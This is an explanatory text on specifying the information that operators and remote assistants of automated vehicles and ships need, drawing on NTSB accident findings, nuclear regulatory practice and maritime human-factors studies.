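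### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

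| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down; no alert |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | No alert |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | No alert |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, outside the car's path | No alert |
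| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it | No alert |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second | No alert; looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; software plans a gradual slowdown | Audible alert |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

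The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it also discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's lane.

Uber suppressed hard braking for one second in case the software had detected a hazard that did not exist, because needless braking is also dangerous. During that second, Uber relied on the operator to recognise the danger and act. By design, the software did not tell her that the second had begun. It alerted her only afterwards, and only if the braking it was permitted to apply could no longer prevent the crash. Uber could have sounded an alert while the software held back the brakes, but the operator would then have received more false alarms.

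An alert at that moment would still have come too late to avoid the collision. The NTSB's braking tests imply that the operator had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time, but the suppression began at 1.2 seconds. To help, the system would have had to alert her earlier that the software was not classifying the object consistently. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but the NTSB describes no display of how the software classified objects.

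About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to a collision alert, she could have stopped in time after an alert at first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, but not after one at 4.2 seconds. At first detection, however, the software had classified the object as a vehicle in another lane, which would not have justified an alert. Although one reaction to a different kind of alert is weak evidence, it suggests that even a good information requirement would have left very little margin with an operator who was not watching the road.

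She was not watching the road because her phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view of the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works).

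Uber had reason to doubt its assumption that operators would pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. But it rarely reviewed the videos from the inward-facing cameras, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. In autumn 2017 it also removed the second person from each car, which let it run more cars.

The Volvo's factory safety system might have helped more than any new display. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

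After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on, stopped suppressing emergency braking and changed how its software predicts the paths of pedestrians. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes improve the car's own response and keep the operator's eyes on the road. They make it less critical for the operator to know how uncertain the software is, but they do not provide that information.

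### A question to a remote assistant, 2026

A remote assistant cannot see the road directly, and so depends even more on the information the system sends. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to wait. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus but did not hit anyone.

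The question combines two facts, so "No" can mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Separate questions would at least reveal which fact the assistant got wrong. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe the images the assistant saw, or give their age or the time the assistant had to answer. The failure could therefore have been in sensing, transmission, or the assistant's attention or understanding.

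*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of US Senator Edward Markey, raises the possibility that a slow connection delivered outdated information. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo reported a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US assistants and both the taxi and the bus were standing still. These facts don't rule out a frozen image or a poor camera angle. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so some drivers with a direct view of the street also failed to stop.

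Waymo says its assistants respond to specific requests and do not monitor vehicles continuously, so they have not watched what led up to each request. About 70 of them are on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The request must therefore include whatever the assistant needs to know about the previous half-minute, such as why the taxi stopped.

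In Austin, the taxi waited, received the wrong answer from an assistant and drove on. The answer therefore worked as a credited human action, although Waymo describes such answers as advice that its software can reject. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. If that were reliably true, an assistant's mistake would matter little and a safety argument would not need to credit the assistant with anything.

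The Austin event is one of many in which Waymo taxis passed school buses, and a remote assistant may have played no part in most of them. In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its software to correct the problem. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, and found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and it told CBS News that it performs better around school buses than human drivers.

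### What accidents can prove

The Three Mile Island accident is enough to show that a control room can have hundreds of instruments and still not give operators the information they need. But accidents cannot show how often missing information causes harm, because investigators seldom study the days when operators lacked information and nothing happened. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and nobody counted how often an operator missed something the software had misclassified.

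After any accident, hindsight also makes it too easy to name a fact that would have led the operator to act differently, and then blame the specification for not supplying it. At Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, and only someone who already knew about the stuck valve could pick out the few that mattered. It is fairer to blame the specification only if the designers could have foreseen the need, the system could have supplied the fact in time, and a competent operator would probably have used it.

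By this standard, the relief valve is a strong case. The incident at Davis-Besse had already shown that operators needed to know the valve's position, a sensor could have measured it, and operators had a second valve that could stop the leak. The 737 MAX's missing disagreement alert is a weaker case, because pilots would have had to connect the alert to a function that the manual did not mention. The late alert in Tempe is the weakest, although giving the operator no earlier warning was still a poor decision.

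Several causes were necessary in each accident, so there is no sensible way to assign missing information a percentage of the blame. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency brakes might have prevented the Tempe crash. The order in which investigators list causes also depends partly on their purpose. The NTSB's chairman stressed that the board's recommendations on the 737 MAX addressed the gap between the reactions Boeing had assumed and pilots' actual reactions, and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

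Comparing an accident flight with a similar flight is more informative than studying the accident alone, but the flights may differ in several ways at once. The earlier Lion Air flight had the same fault and landed safely, but it had a different crew and differed in many other respects. Boeing later changed MCAS, the alerts, the manual and the training together, so the effect of better information cannot be separated from that of the other changes in the aircraft's later record.

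To isolate the effect of missing information, someone has to vary the information while keeping the fault and the task the same. Boeing could have started before the first delivery by feeding a false angle-of-attack reading into its simulator, along with all the alerts it would trigger, and timing how long pilots took to switch off the stabiliser motor.

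## Listing the decisions that are left to a person

To plan a trial like that, a team has to know which actions its design requires from people. The safety documents may describe an action in a page or in half a sentence, and they leave a few out entirely. The team therefore starts by collecting the actions in one table, with a row for each decision a person has to make.

### Finding the credited actions

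Decisions left to a person can appear in the specification, the concept of operations (a description of who will use the system and how) and the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use). In a specification, verbs such as "alert", "request" and "hand over" are clues because each implies that someone will respond. For example, the requirement "The vehicle shall request assistance when its path is blocked" relies on an assistant to answer correctly.

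Safety cases often give a credited action as the reason a hazard needs no further work. "The operator will intervene" is an obvious example. "The crew will recognise the failure" credits people with a diagnosis rather than an action. "The fault will be detected and isolated" may also depend on a person, since the wording leaves open who or what will detect the fault. A credit can also be hidden in a number. A risk calculation that includes a 1 in 100 chance that the operator fails to respond depends on her responding the other 99 times. Boeing's rating of an MCAS fault as "major" similarly depended on what pilots would do.

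Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, warn against answering every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that". They regard a person who stands by to intervene as a safety function, so developers have to argue that this function will work reliably. They also recommend starting the analysis with a system that has no pure safety features, including any operator who is there only for safety. Analysts can use this approach to find undocumented reliance on a person by removing the person from each hazard scenario and checking what still prevents the harm. If nothing does, the design relies on a human action.

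Nuclear regulators have had to look for these actions for decades. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, expects evidence for human actions in three situations, each of which has an equivalent in a taxi service:

- A rule protects people, such as a ban on approving paths across railway lines.
- Someone has to start a safety system by hand, such as a remote emergency stop.
- An automatic safety system needs human support, such as a cleaner who keeps the cameras clear.

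The NRC tells its reviewers to look for important actions in several analyses of the same plant. It warns that these actions may be scattered over multiple tables, which has delayed reviews. If an accident analysis credits an action, the NRC treats the action as significant even if it is not significant in the plant's risk calculation.

The documents may also be out of date. When the NRC revised its fire protection rules, the issue was that many US plants relied on operators to work equipment by hand instead of on fire barriers or separation. An analyst therefore has to ask the people who run the system what they actually do.

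### Filling in the table

The following rows are invented. They concern the taxi service and a test car with an operator behind the wheel.

| Trigger | Decision | Action | Deadline | Consequence of error | Who holds the information now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A taxi stops behind a van | Will the oncoming lane stay clear for long enough? | Approve or refuse the path | Within 2 seconds of the picture arriving | Head-on collision, or a blocked street | The taxi's software; the assistant has only video |
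| A test car detects an obstacle that it cannot classify | Does the operator need to brake? | Brake | 4.6 seconds after detection | Collision at up to 72 km/h | The car's software |
| A technician replaces a radar | Is the new radar aligned correctly? | Release the car or keep it in the depot | Before the next trip | The car misjudges where other vehicles are | The calibration tool's log |

The trigger should be an event in the world rather than the alarm that is supposed to report it, because a row that begins "the alarm sounds" leaves out every case in which the alarm fails. The consequences should cover both wrongly approving a path and wrongly refusing one, since an assistant who wrongly refuses a path can leave a taxi blocking an ambulance.

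The last column shows where information is missing. If the person who decides does not have the information, the specification needs a requirement to get it to her. In the test car, the software detects that it cannot classify the obstacle, but the operator is unaware of this.

### Dividing a decision between person and machine

Each row assigns a decision to one person, but the machine can often do part of the work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed a method called interdependence analysis to work out how people and robots can help each other. It has six steps:

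1. Break the task into subtasks, and list the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that each one needs.
2. List the possible teams. In each, one party performs the subtask and the others support it.
3. Grade how well the performer could do the subtask alone.
4. Grade how much each supporter could help.
5. Compare the grades to find where help is necessary and where it is merely useful.
6. For each kind of help that the design will include, write down what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other.

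The grades are colours, whose meaning depends on the role:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

To observe, in this method, is to have access to the relevant parts of the other party's status and knowledge. To predict is to know its next actions well enough to rely on them. To direct is to be able to change its behaviour, by a command or just a warning. For the taxi behind the van, an invented analysis might look like this:

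| Subtask | Taxi as performer | Assistant as supporter | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track oncoming vehicles | Yellow: sometimes loses a motorcycle | Yellow: may spot it on the video | She observes the video and the taxi's tracks, and can direct the taxi to wait |
| Decide whether the van is parked | Orange: recognises a van, but cannot tell whether it is about to leave | Orange: can judge from its lights and the people around it | She observes the van, can predict that the taxi will wait for her answer, and directs its plan with that answer |
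| Steer around the van | Green: can follow the path | Red: her corrections would arrive too late | She can predict the path before she approves it, but nobody relies on her to correct the steering |

The taxi also needs information about the assistant. It must be able to observe whether she is still connected and predict how long she will take, so that it can determine when to stop waiting.

The assistant cannot help with the steering because the taxi would travel about 11 metres during the 3-second delay between the camera taking a picture and her command taking effect. Johnson and colleagues met the same limit in a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The organisers imposed a network delay of at least half a second, so an operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance. The team therefore worked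 hard to make the robot walk reliably on its own.

If a task matters for safety, an orange supporter's help is always a credited human action, because the task fails without it. A yellow supporter's help is a credited human action only if the safety case relies on the extra reliability. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier robot, built by Fong, that showed its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself. A safety argument for such a robot would have to hold even when the robot guesses without the operator's answer.

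In the competition, the robot had to pick up a hose. The team tried to automate this by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grasp during playback. The team then let the operator see each movement in advance, but the operator still had to abort the sequence if a movement was bad. The method worked well only once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement. The team used 50 such sequences in the five hose runs and recovered from all eight that failed.

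The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. All the teams operated the same simulated robot, but their software and operator interfaces differed in many ways, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence for the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it.

They also point out that help creates new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog to navigate then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Likewise, once an assistant can approve a path, someone has to decide when to withdraw the approval. That decision needs its own row in the table, so the team has to repeat the analysis as the design changes.

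### Working out the time budget

The test car's deadline of 4.6 seconds is calculated from invented figures. The car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and detects an obstacle 120 metres ahead. The operator can brake at 7 metres per second squared.

- The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration: 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres.
- That leaves 120 − 28.6 = 91.4 metres before she has to start braking.
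- At 20 metres per second, the car covers this distance in about 4.6 seconds.

These 4.6 seconds are the time budget. Suppose the software takes 1 second to confirm that the obstacle is real, the alert takes 1 second to sound and get the operator's attention, and she needs 2 seconds to understand the situation and press the brake. The total is 4 seconds, so the car stops about 11 metres short of the obstacle.

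If the engineers add one second of confirmation to reduce false alarms, a motive that also played a part in Tempe, the total rises to 5 seconds. The operator reacts as quickly as before, but when she brakes, the car has 20 metres left and needs 28.6 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second, or 39 km/h.

The deadline also depends on the car's speed and how hard it can brake. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the deadline is 3.5 seconds. At 25 metres per second on a dry road, it is 3 seconds. The original 4-second sequence is too long in both cases, so the table should record the speed and braking assumed for each deadline.

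Even on the dry road at the lower speed, the spare 0.6 seconds may not be enough. For credited actions in nuclear plants, the NRC requires a justified margin between the time available and the time needed. One margin it accepts is the longest time operators need to recover from any single credible error. If the test car's operator might lose a second by looking in the wrong direction first, the 4-second sequence would not meet that standard.

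The time required is harder to establish than the time available, because it depends on people. The NRC accepts estimates from interviews, mock-ups and expert panels, but warns that expert judgement can be biased. It also accepts a US industry standard for breaking down the task, but notes that the standard's time intervals came from tests with analogue controls and may not suit digital ones. Braking times estimated for drivers who are already steering would be similarly doubtful for someone who has watched a car drive itself for an hour.

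### When to withdraw credit

If the necessary information cannot reach a person early enough for her to act with time to spare, the safety argument must not rely on her to act. Training her harder or telling her to pay attention does not give her more time. The designers have to do that or give the task to the machine.

In the example, slowing the car to 15 metres per second would increase the time budget to 6.9 seconds, so the operator would have time to act even with 2 seconds of confirmation. Alternatively, the car could brake automatically at the original speed as soon as those 2 seconds are over. It would travel 40 metres during confirmation and 28.6 metres while braking, and would stop more than 50 metres before the obstacle. Automatic braking could also cause needless stops, and the safety case would have to cover that risk.

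The NRC also tells applicants to consider automation if they cannot make a manual action succeed. The British rule is stricter. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* explains the principle that safety systems should start automatically, with no need for human intervention, for fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes. The design of the UK ABWR, a reactor that ONR assessed, does not rely on operator intervention at the plant in the first 30 minutes after a fault. The British principles may change, because ONR has put *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) out for consultation.

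A thirty-minute limit would make no sense for cars, since attentive drivers brake in time every day. But a fixed limit has the advantage that anyone who wants to credit a faster human response has to justify the exception.

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, would rely on the operator in fewer cases. They advise designers of highly autonomous warships to avoid, where possible, having an operator monitor the automation or take over at short notice. Like Bainbridge, they expect the automation to need help in the hardest situations, and they add that the operator may be out of practice by then. They would either keep the operator in control or automate the whole task and accept that the automation will occasionally fail. They argue from general knowledge of human performance, not from a trial, and their argument is strongest when the operator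 must act quickly. It applies less to a taxi that has stopped safely, which can usually wait while an assistant studies the street.

Withdrawing credit for the operator is not a reason to remove the brake pedal or the alert. She may still prevent a collision even if, according to the calculation, she cannot be relied on to do so, and she needs information to do it.

### How the list goes wrong

A list covers only normal operation if every trigger is a request from the automation. It has no row for a taxi that misreads a street and doesn't request help. The NRC requires designers to analyse how people will notice that automation has failed or degraded, and what they will do instead. Designers may count only alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event. If the taxi's data link fails, for example, the response cannot be "the assistant stops the taxi remotely", because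 her command needs the same link.

If everyone in the table has the same job title, the team has probably forgotten maintenance and recovery. Alexander and colleagues cite two maintenance errors that led to crashes of uncrewed aircraft, and a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve one that had come down. A crew sent to tow a taxi has to decide whether it is safe to approach, and needs to know whether the taxi might still move.

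Handovers between people are also easy to miss. One assistant might refuse a path because she has seen a child run behind the van, and then finish her shift. Her replacement sees only a waiting taxi and an empty lane. If the last column of the table lists only machines, nobody has considered what one person must tell another.

The most serious omission may be the other vehicles the operator is supervising. Alexander and colleagues note that making a single operator responsible is often legally and politically convenient but can lead to a poor approach to safety. Frizell and Weir describe a team in which automation replaces two people and one remaining operator monitors both of their tasks. Each task may look manageable by itself, even if the two together are not.

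Suppose one assistant serves ten taxis, each taxi requests help three times an hour, and each request takes her 40 seconds. She is busy for only 20 minutes an hour, but if requests come at random, about one in three will arrive while she is busy. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all ten taxis request help at once, the last one waits six minutes. A table is flawed if an assistant could meet its deadlines only when she has nothing else to do. To find this flaw, the team should assume the smallest crew that will ever be on duty and several triggers at once, then check every deadline again.

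## Deriving information needs from the operator's goals

The table of decisions records who must decide what, and by when, but not every fact that person needs to decide well. To find the missing facts, human-factors specialists often start from the operator's goals. In goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley describes in *Determining SA Requirements*, an analyst breaks these goals into decisions, then identifies the information needed for each decision.

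Researchers in Norway have used the method for ships that avoid collisions by themselves. On an ordinary ship, a navigator watches the traffic by eye and on radar, and manoeuvres according to the international collision regulations (COLREGs). When two motor ships' courses cross, for example, one must give way and the other must keep its course and speed. On an autonomous ship, software would do this work, and a supervisor in a control centre on shore would take over if necessary. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, turned an analysis of the supervisor's information needs into a set of displays.

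### From a role to a list of facts

The analyst first chooses a single role. The navigator and the supervisor both want to avoid a collision, but the navigator chooses a manoeuvre, whereas the supervisor judges the software's choice. A list of the navigator's information needs would therefore omit the software's plan. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, addresses this by comparing the supervisor's work with a baseline of the navigator's present work. Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, chose a much narrower role, covering only docking in areas where ships must use a pilot.

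Then the analyst interviews people who do the job, preferably one at a time so that the most senior person does not answer for everyone. For van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), 11 navigators took part in interviews and observations on the bridge. The analysis also drew on the COLREGs, operating procedures, traffic situations and case studies. Written rules are useful because experienced people follow them without thinking and may forget to mention them in interviews.

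The interviewer asks what the navigator is trying to achieve, what could prevent it, and what she would want to know if any fact were available. The last question can reveal needs that no instrument meets. At Three Mile Island, it might have led an operator to ask for the water level in the reactor vessel, which the control room could not show.

Designers are a poor substitute for operators as a source of information needs. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* compares interviews with designers to interviews with navigators on two ferries that can dock automatically. The navigators described moving into a backup role, and the designers' account of the work did not seem to match theirs. Some navigators praised how the automation docked in fog, but one said that it could "do weird things". An analyst who had interviewed only designers might not have learned that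 crews need warning of such behaviour.

The analyst next separates goals from tasks. Checking the radar is a task. If asked why she does it, the navigator might say that she wants to know whether the other ship will pass clear, and if asked why again, that she wants to avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision is a goal, and it remains when the equipment changes. Someone still has to make sure that an autonomous ship does not hit anything, even though nobody has to turn a wheel.

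The goals are then arranged in a tree. At the top might be "bring the ship safely to port", with "avoid collisions" and "avoid running aground" beneath it. The tree does not set the order of work, because a supervisor pursues several goals at once and they can conflict. For example, a turn that avoids another ship may lead into shallow water.

Under each of the lowest goals, the analyst writes the decisions as questions. "Will the manoeuvre keep us clear of every ship?" indicates what the supervisor has to find out, which "Monitor the manoeuvre" does not. A question that a single reading can answer, such as "How fast is the other ship?", is too small to count as a decision and belongs in the list of information under the decision it supports.

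Finally, the analyst lists the information that each decision needs at the three levels of situation awareness. One branch for the supervisor might look like this:

- **Goal:** avoid collisions
- **Subgoal:** make sure that the system avoids the ship ahead
- **Decision:** will the planned manoeuvre keep us clear of every ship, or do I need to take over?
- **Level 1, perception:** the planned track for the next 18 minutes; the planned turn, 12 degrees to starboard; the planned speed; the types and positions of nearby ships
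- **Level 2, comprehension:** which ship is on a collision course; that the two ships are meeting head-on; that the system intends to give way; where it has room to manoeuvre
- **Level 3, projection:** how close the ship will pass to each of the others on the planned track; how much time is left to take over

The goals, the question and the Level 3 items are illustrative. The other items come from a head-on encounter that van de Merwe and colleagues used to develop their displays.

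Other experts then check the list of information needs, as Van de Merwe had them do in workshops. Analysts can give the experts a traffic situation and only the listed information, then ask whether they could decide what to do. If the experts ask for something else, the list is missing an item. If they ignore an item in every situation, it may be unnecessary, or it may matter only when something fails. Agreement among navigators is some evidence that the list is right, but people with the same training and experience can all overlook the same need.

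### What the list leaves open and how it goes wrong

The list does not specify when the supervisor needs each item, which items matter most, or how to present them. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would meet in 12 minutes if they were 6 nautical miles apart, and in one minute if they were half a nautical mile apart. The branch above applies to both cases, but in the second the supervisor would barely have time to read it. The deadlines have to come from the time budgets in the table of decisions, and the required accuracy from similar calculations.

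The analysis deliberately leaves out how information is presented, but someone still has to choose among the items. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that their task analysis does not determine how much information to disclose, or when, and that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor. Van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath make a related distinction in *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*. They treat the awareness a person requires as a subset of the information needs, and this subset depends on the system and the individual as well as on goals and tasks.

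The easiest mistake when listing what an operator needs to know is to copy the present displays. An analyst studying a ship's bridge might write "AIS data", after the radio system with which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. The supervisor needs to know where other vessels are and where they are going, and AIS is only one source of that information. Small boats often do not carry AIS, so a designer could fully meet a requirement for "AIS data" and still leave these boats off the screen.

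Vague entries in a list of information needs cause trouble later. Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *Mission-oriented situation awareness information requirements of submariners*, complain that many studies stress the importance of identifying information requirements but do not define the items precisely. An entry such as "traffic information" could mean a count of nearby ships or the predicted track of each one.

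For an autonomous system, the most serious mistake may be to list facts about the outside world and leave out facts about the automation. A navigator on a conventional ship has no reason to ask whether another controller has detected a fishing boat, so she is unlikely to mention that question in an interview about her present work. The analyst has to go through the finished questions again and ask what the supervisor would need to know about the software to answer each one.

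### Helping experts to recall what they know

Experienced people often cannot list what they rely on, because they notice much of it without effort. Two interview techniques can help.

In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s in work with fire commanders, the expert talks through a difficult incident from her own experience. The interview goes over the same incident several times:

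1. The expert chooses an incident in which her decisions made a difference, and tells the story.
2. She and the interviewer put the events on a timeline and mark each point where she made a decision or changed her view of the situation.
3. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen, what else she considered doing and what she would have liked to know.
4. The interviewer changes the facts and asks what she would have done then, or where a beginner might have gone wrong.

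Suppose a navigator tells an interviewer about a night when a ferry failed to give way. She began to worry when it was three miles off, because it was getting closer while its bearing (its direction from her ship) had stayed the same for four minutes, which meant the two ships were on a collision course. Ferries on that route also usually turn early. A list of information needs drawn up in an office would probably include the ferry's position and course. From her account, the interviewer can add how long the bearing has been constant and when such a ship would normally have turned. If the interviewer then asks what would have happened had the ferry slowed down, she may say that she also needs to be told about changes of speed, which are hard to see at night.

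The method depends on memory, and people who know how an incident ended may remember the early signs as clearer than they were. A recording of the radar screen would help to check their accounts. Each incident also takes a lot of time to study, so analysts usually cover only a few.

The knowledge audit covers a wider range of skills in a single interview. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published it in 1998 as part of a simplified set of methods for people who are not specialists in cognitive analysis. The interviewer asks for an example of each skill on a prepared list of those that experts tend to have, such as noticing subtle cues or recognising when equipment is misleading. The answers below are invented.

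| Question | Navigator's answer | Information the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| When did you notice something that others missed? | A tug's lights showed that it was towing a barge | Whether a vessel has a tow, and how far the tow extends |
| When did you realise that something was wrong? | A ship's broadcast position did not match its radar echo | Any disagreement between sensors about a vessel's position |
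| When did your equipment mislead you? | Heavy rain hid small boats from the radar | The distance at which the system can currently detect a small boat |

The last two rows concern the limits of the equipment, which interviewees may not mention if asked only about goals. With either technique, the analyst still has to connect each new item to a decision and check with other experts that it is more than one person's habit before it becomes a requirement.

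### Sorting the ship supervisor's information

To decide what the supervisor should see first, van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the information by the stage at which the software uses or produces it. They took the stages from a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 to help designers decide what to automate:

- **Information acquisition:** detecting and identifying other vessels
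- **Information analysis:** working out which vessels pose a risk
- **Decision selection:** choosing a manoeuvre
- **Action implementation:** carrying it out

The software works through these stages in order, but the displays present them in almost the reverse order. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all, and so needs its decisions and planned actions before its reasoning. The fourth stage involves only execution, with no further processing of information, so it did not get a layer of its own. This left three layers, each added on top of the last:

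| Layer | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Decisions and planned actions | The planned track in three steps of six minutes each; current and next actions, including speed; the letters "GW" if the ship intends to give way |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course, in red; another ship that affects the manoeuvre, in orange; the type of conflict; where the ship can manoeuvre in the next six minutes; what the system considered in choosing a safe speed |
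| Inputs | A marker on every vessel that the system has detected, with its classification; the status of the sensors |

The team designed the displays over several rounds, then showed five traffic situations to two navigators independent of the project. One had five years of experience and the other 19. They thought aloud about what the system would do, which is closer to a supervisor's job than saying what they would do themselves. The team used their comments to revise the displays. Two reviewers are too few to establish that supervisors will notice when the system is wrong. Van de Merwe later tested the approach in an experiment with 34 navigators.

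Showing decisions first makes sense for a supervisor with little time, but it can hide errors in the inputs. Suppose the system has failed to detect a fishing boat that is visible on the radar screen. The first layer shows a planned track, which might look reasonable. The second highlights only the vessels the system considers relevant, so the unmarked boat could be one it has judged harmless or one it has missed. The supervisor can tell which only in the third layer, and she may have no reason to open it. Marking every detected vessel in all three layers would solve this but add some clutter.

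*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) partly supports the choice to start with the plan. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But adding layers did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

### When nobody has done the job

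The ship researchers could interview navigators because supervisors will have the same basic goal. When a new system has no such close predecessor, analysts can start from a written scenario and work out what decisions the operator would face.

In *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions*, Massie, Nehme and Cummings (2007) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the goals of an operator supervising several unmanned vehicles to derive the information that operator needs. They used hybrid cognitive task analysis, a method Nehme, Scott, Cummings and Furusho had described the year before. In the scenario, a future warship has to land a special forces team deep inside a bay. An operator on board supervises unmanned vehicles that map the seabed, look for mines, watch for threats and protect the ship and the team.

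The analysts used the scenario to draw event flow diagrams, in which rectangles represent the operator's actions and diamonds represent decisions. The main loop covers checking new images and monitoring the vehicles' paths and schedules. Other loops cover destroying mines, tracking targets, reassigning vehicles and changing routes. An alarm can interrupt any loop, but the operator may postpone her response, for example if she is dealing with a target and the alarm is not critical. The diagrams describe tasks rather than particular vehicles, so they still apply if the navy changes the number of vehicles or divides them between two operators.

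The analysts then looked more closely at two complicated decisions, whether a target is a potential threat and which vehicle to reassign. For each they drew a decision ladder, a diagram devised by Jens Rasmussen that shows the steps between noticing that a decision is needed and acting on it, including shortcuts. To reassign a vehicle, the operator specifies the equipment and location she needs, and a computer lists the suitable vehicles nearby. If there is only one, she takes it and skips most of the remaining steps. Otherwise, she looks first for the vehicles with the most spare time, then for those whose present task is no more important than the new one. Next to the steps, the analysts wrote what the display would have to provide.

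In the last stage, they derived information from the event flows at the three levels of awareness and combined it with the needs from the ladders. Each item from the event flows has a code for every decision or action it serves, so a reader can look up any decision. For "Is vehicle capable of neutralizing mine?", the items are:

| Level | Information |
|---|---|
| Perception | The vehicle's health and status |
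| Comprehension | The vehicle's limitations; which vehicles can destroy this type of mine; help with classifying the mine; earlier conversations with others involved in the mission |
| Projection | How likely the vehicle is to complete its orders; what the orders could mean for the mission and the region |

The codes also make gaps easier to find. Before a vehicle destroys a mine, the operator has to decide whether the area is clear. The items listed for this decision are the positions of all vehicles and probable mines, and the uncertainty about where vehicles and boundaries will be. None covers how far a vehicle has to be from the explosion, or how long the slowest one needs to reach that distance. The final list does call for the boundaries of hazardous areas throughout the mission, which might include the danger zone around a mine, but a designer would have to guess that.

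Massie and colleagues identified 135 requirements in 15 groups. Seven groups apply at all times and the other eight in particular circumstances, and many individual requirements are also conditional. For instance, the operator always needs to know the coverage and schedule of the communications links, but needs a link's duration and chance of success only when it is active. The method therefore specifies some of the timing that goal-directed task analysis leaves open, but none of the 135 requirements includes a figure for accuracy or permissible delay. Nine of them describe controls, such as the ability to change a target's status, rather than information.

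One group covers what the operator needs to know when she returns to a task after an interruption, including how long she was away, which orders changed, what her vehicles missed and which alarms she postponed. People who have operated only one vehicle might not think of these needs, but they matter greatly to someone who supervises several. The analysts did not work out what operators need to know when they share vehicles or hand them over, which they say would take further work.

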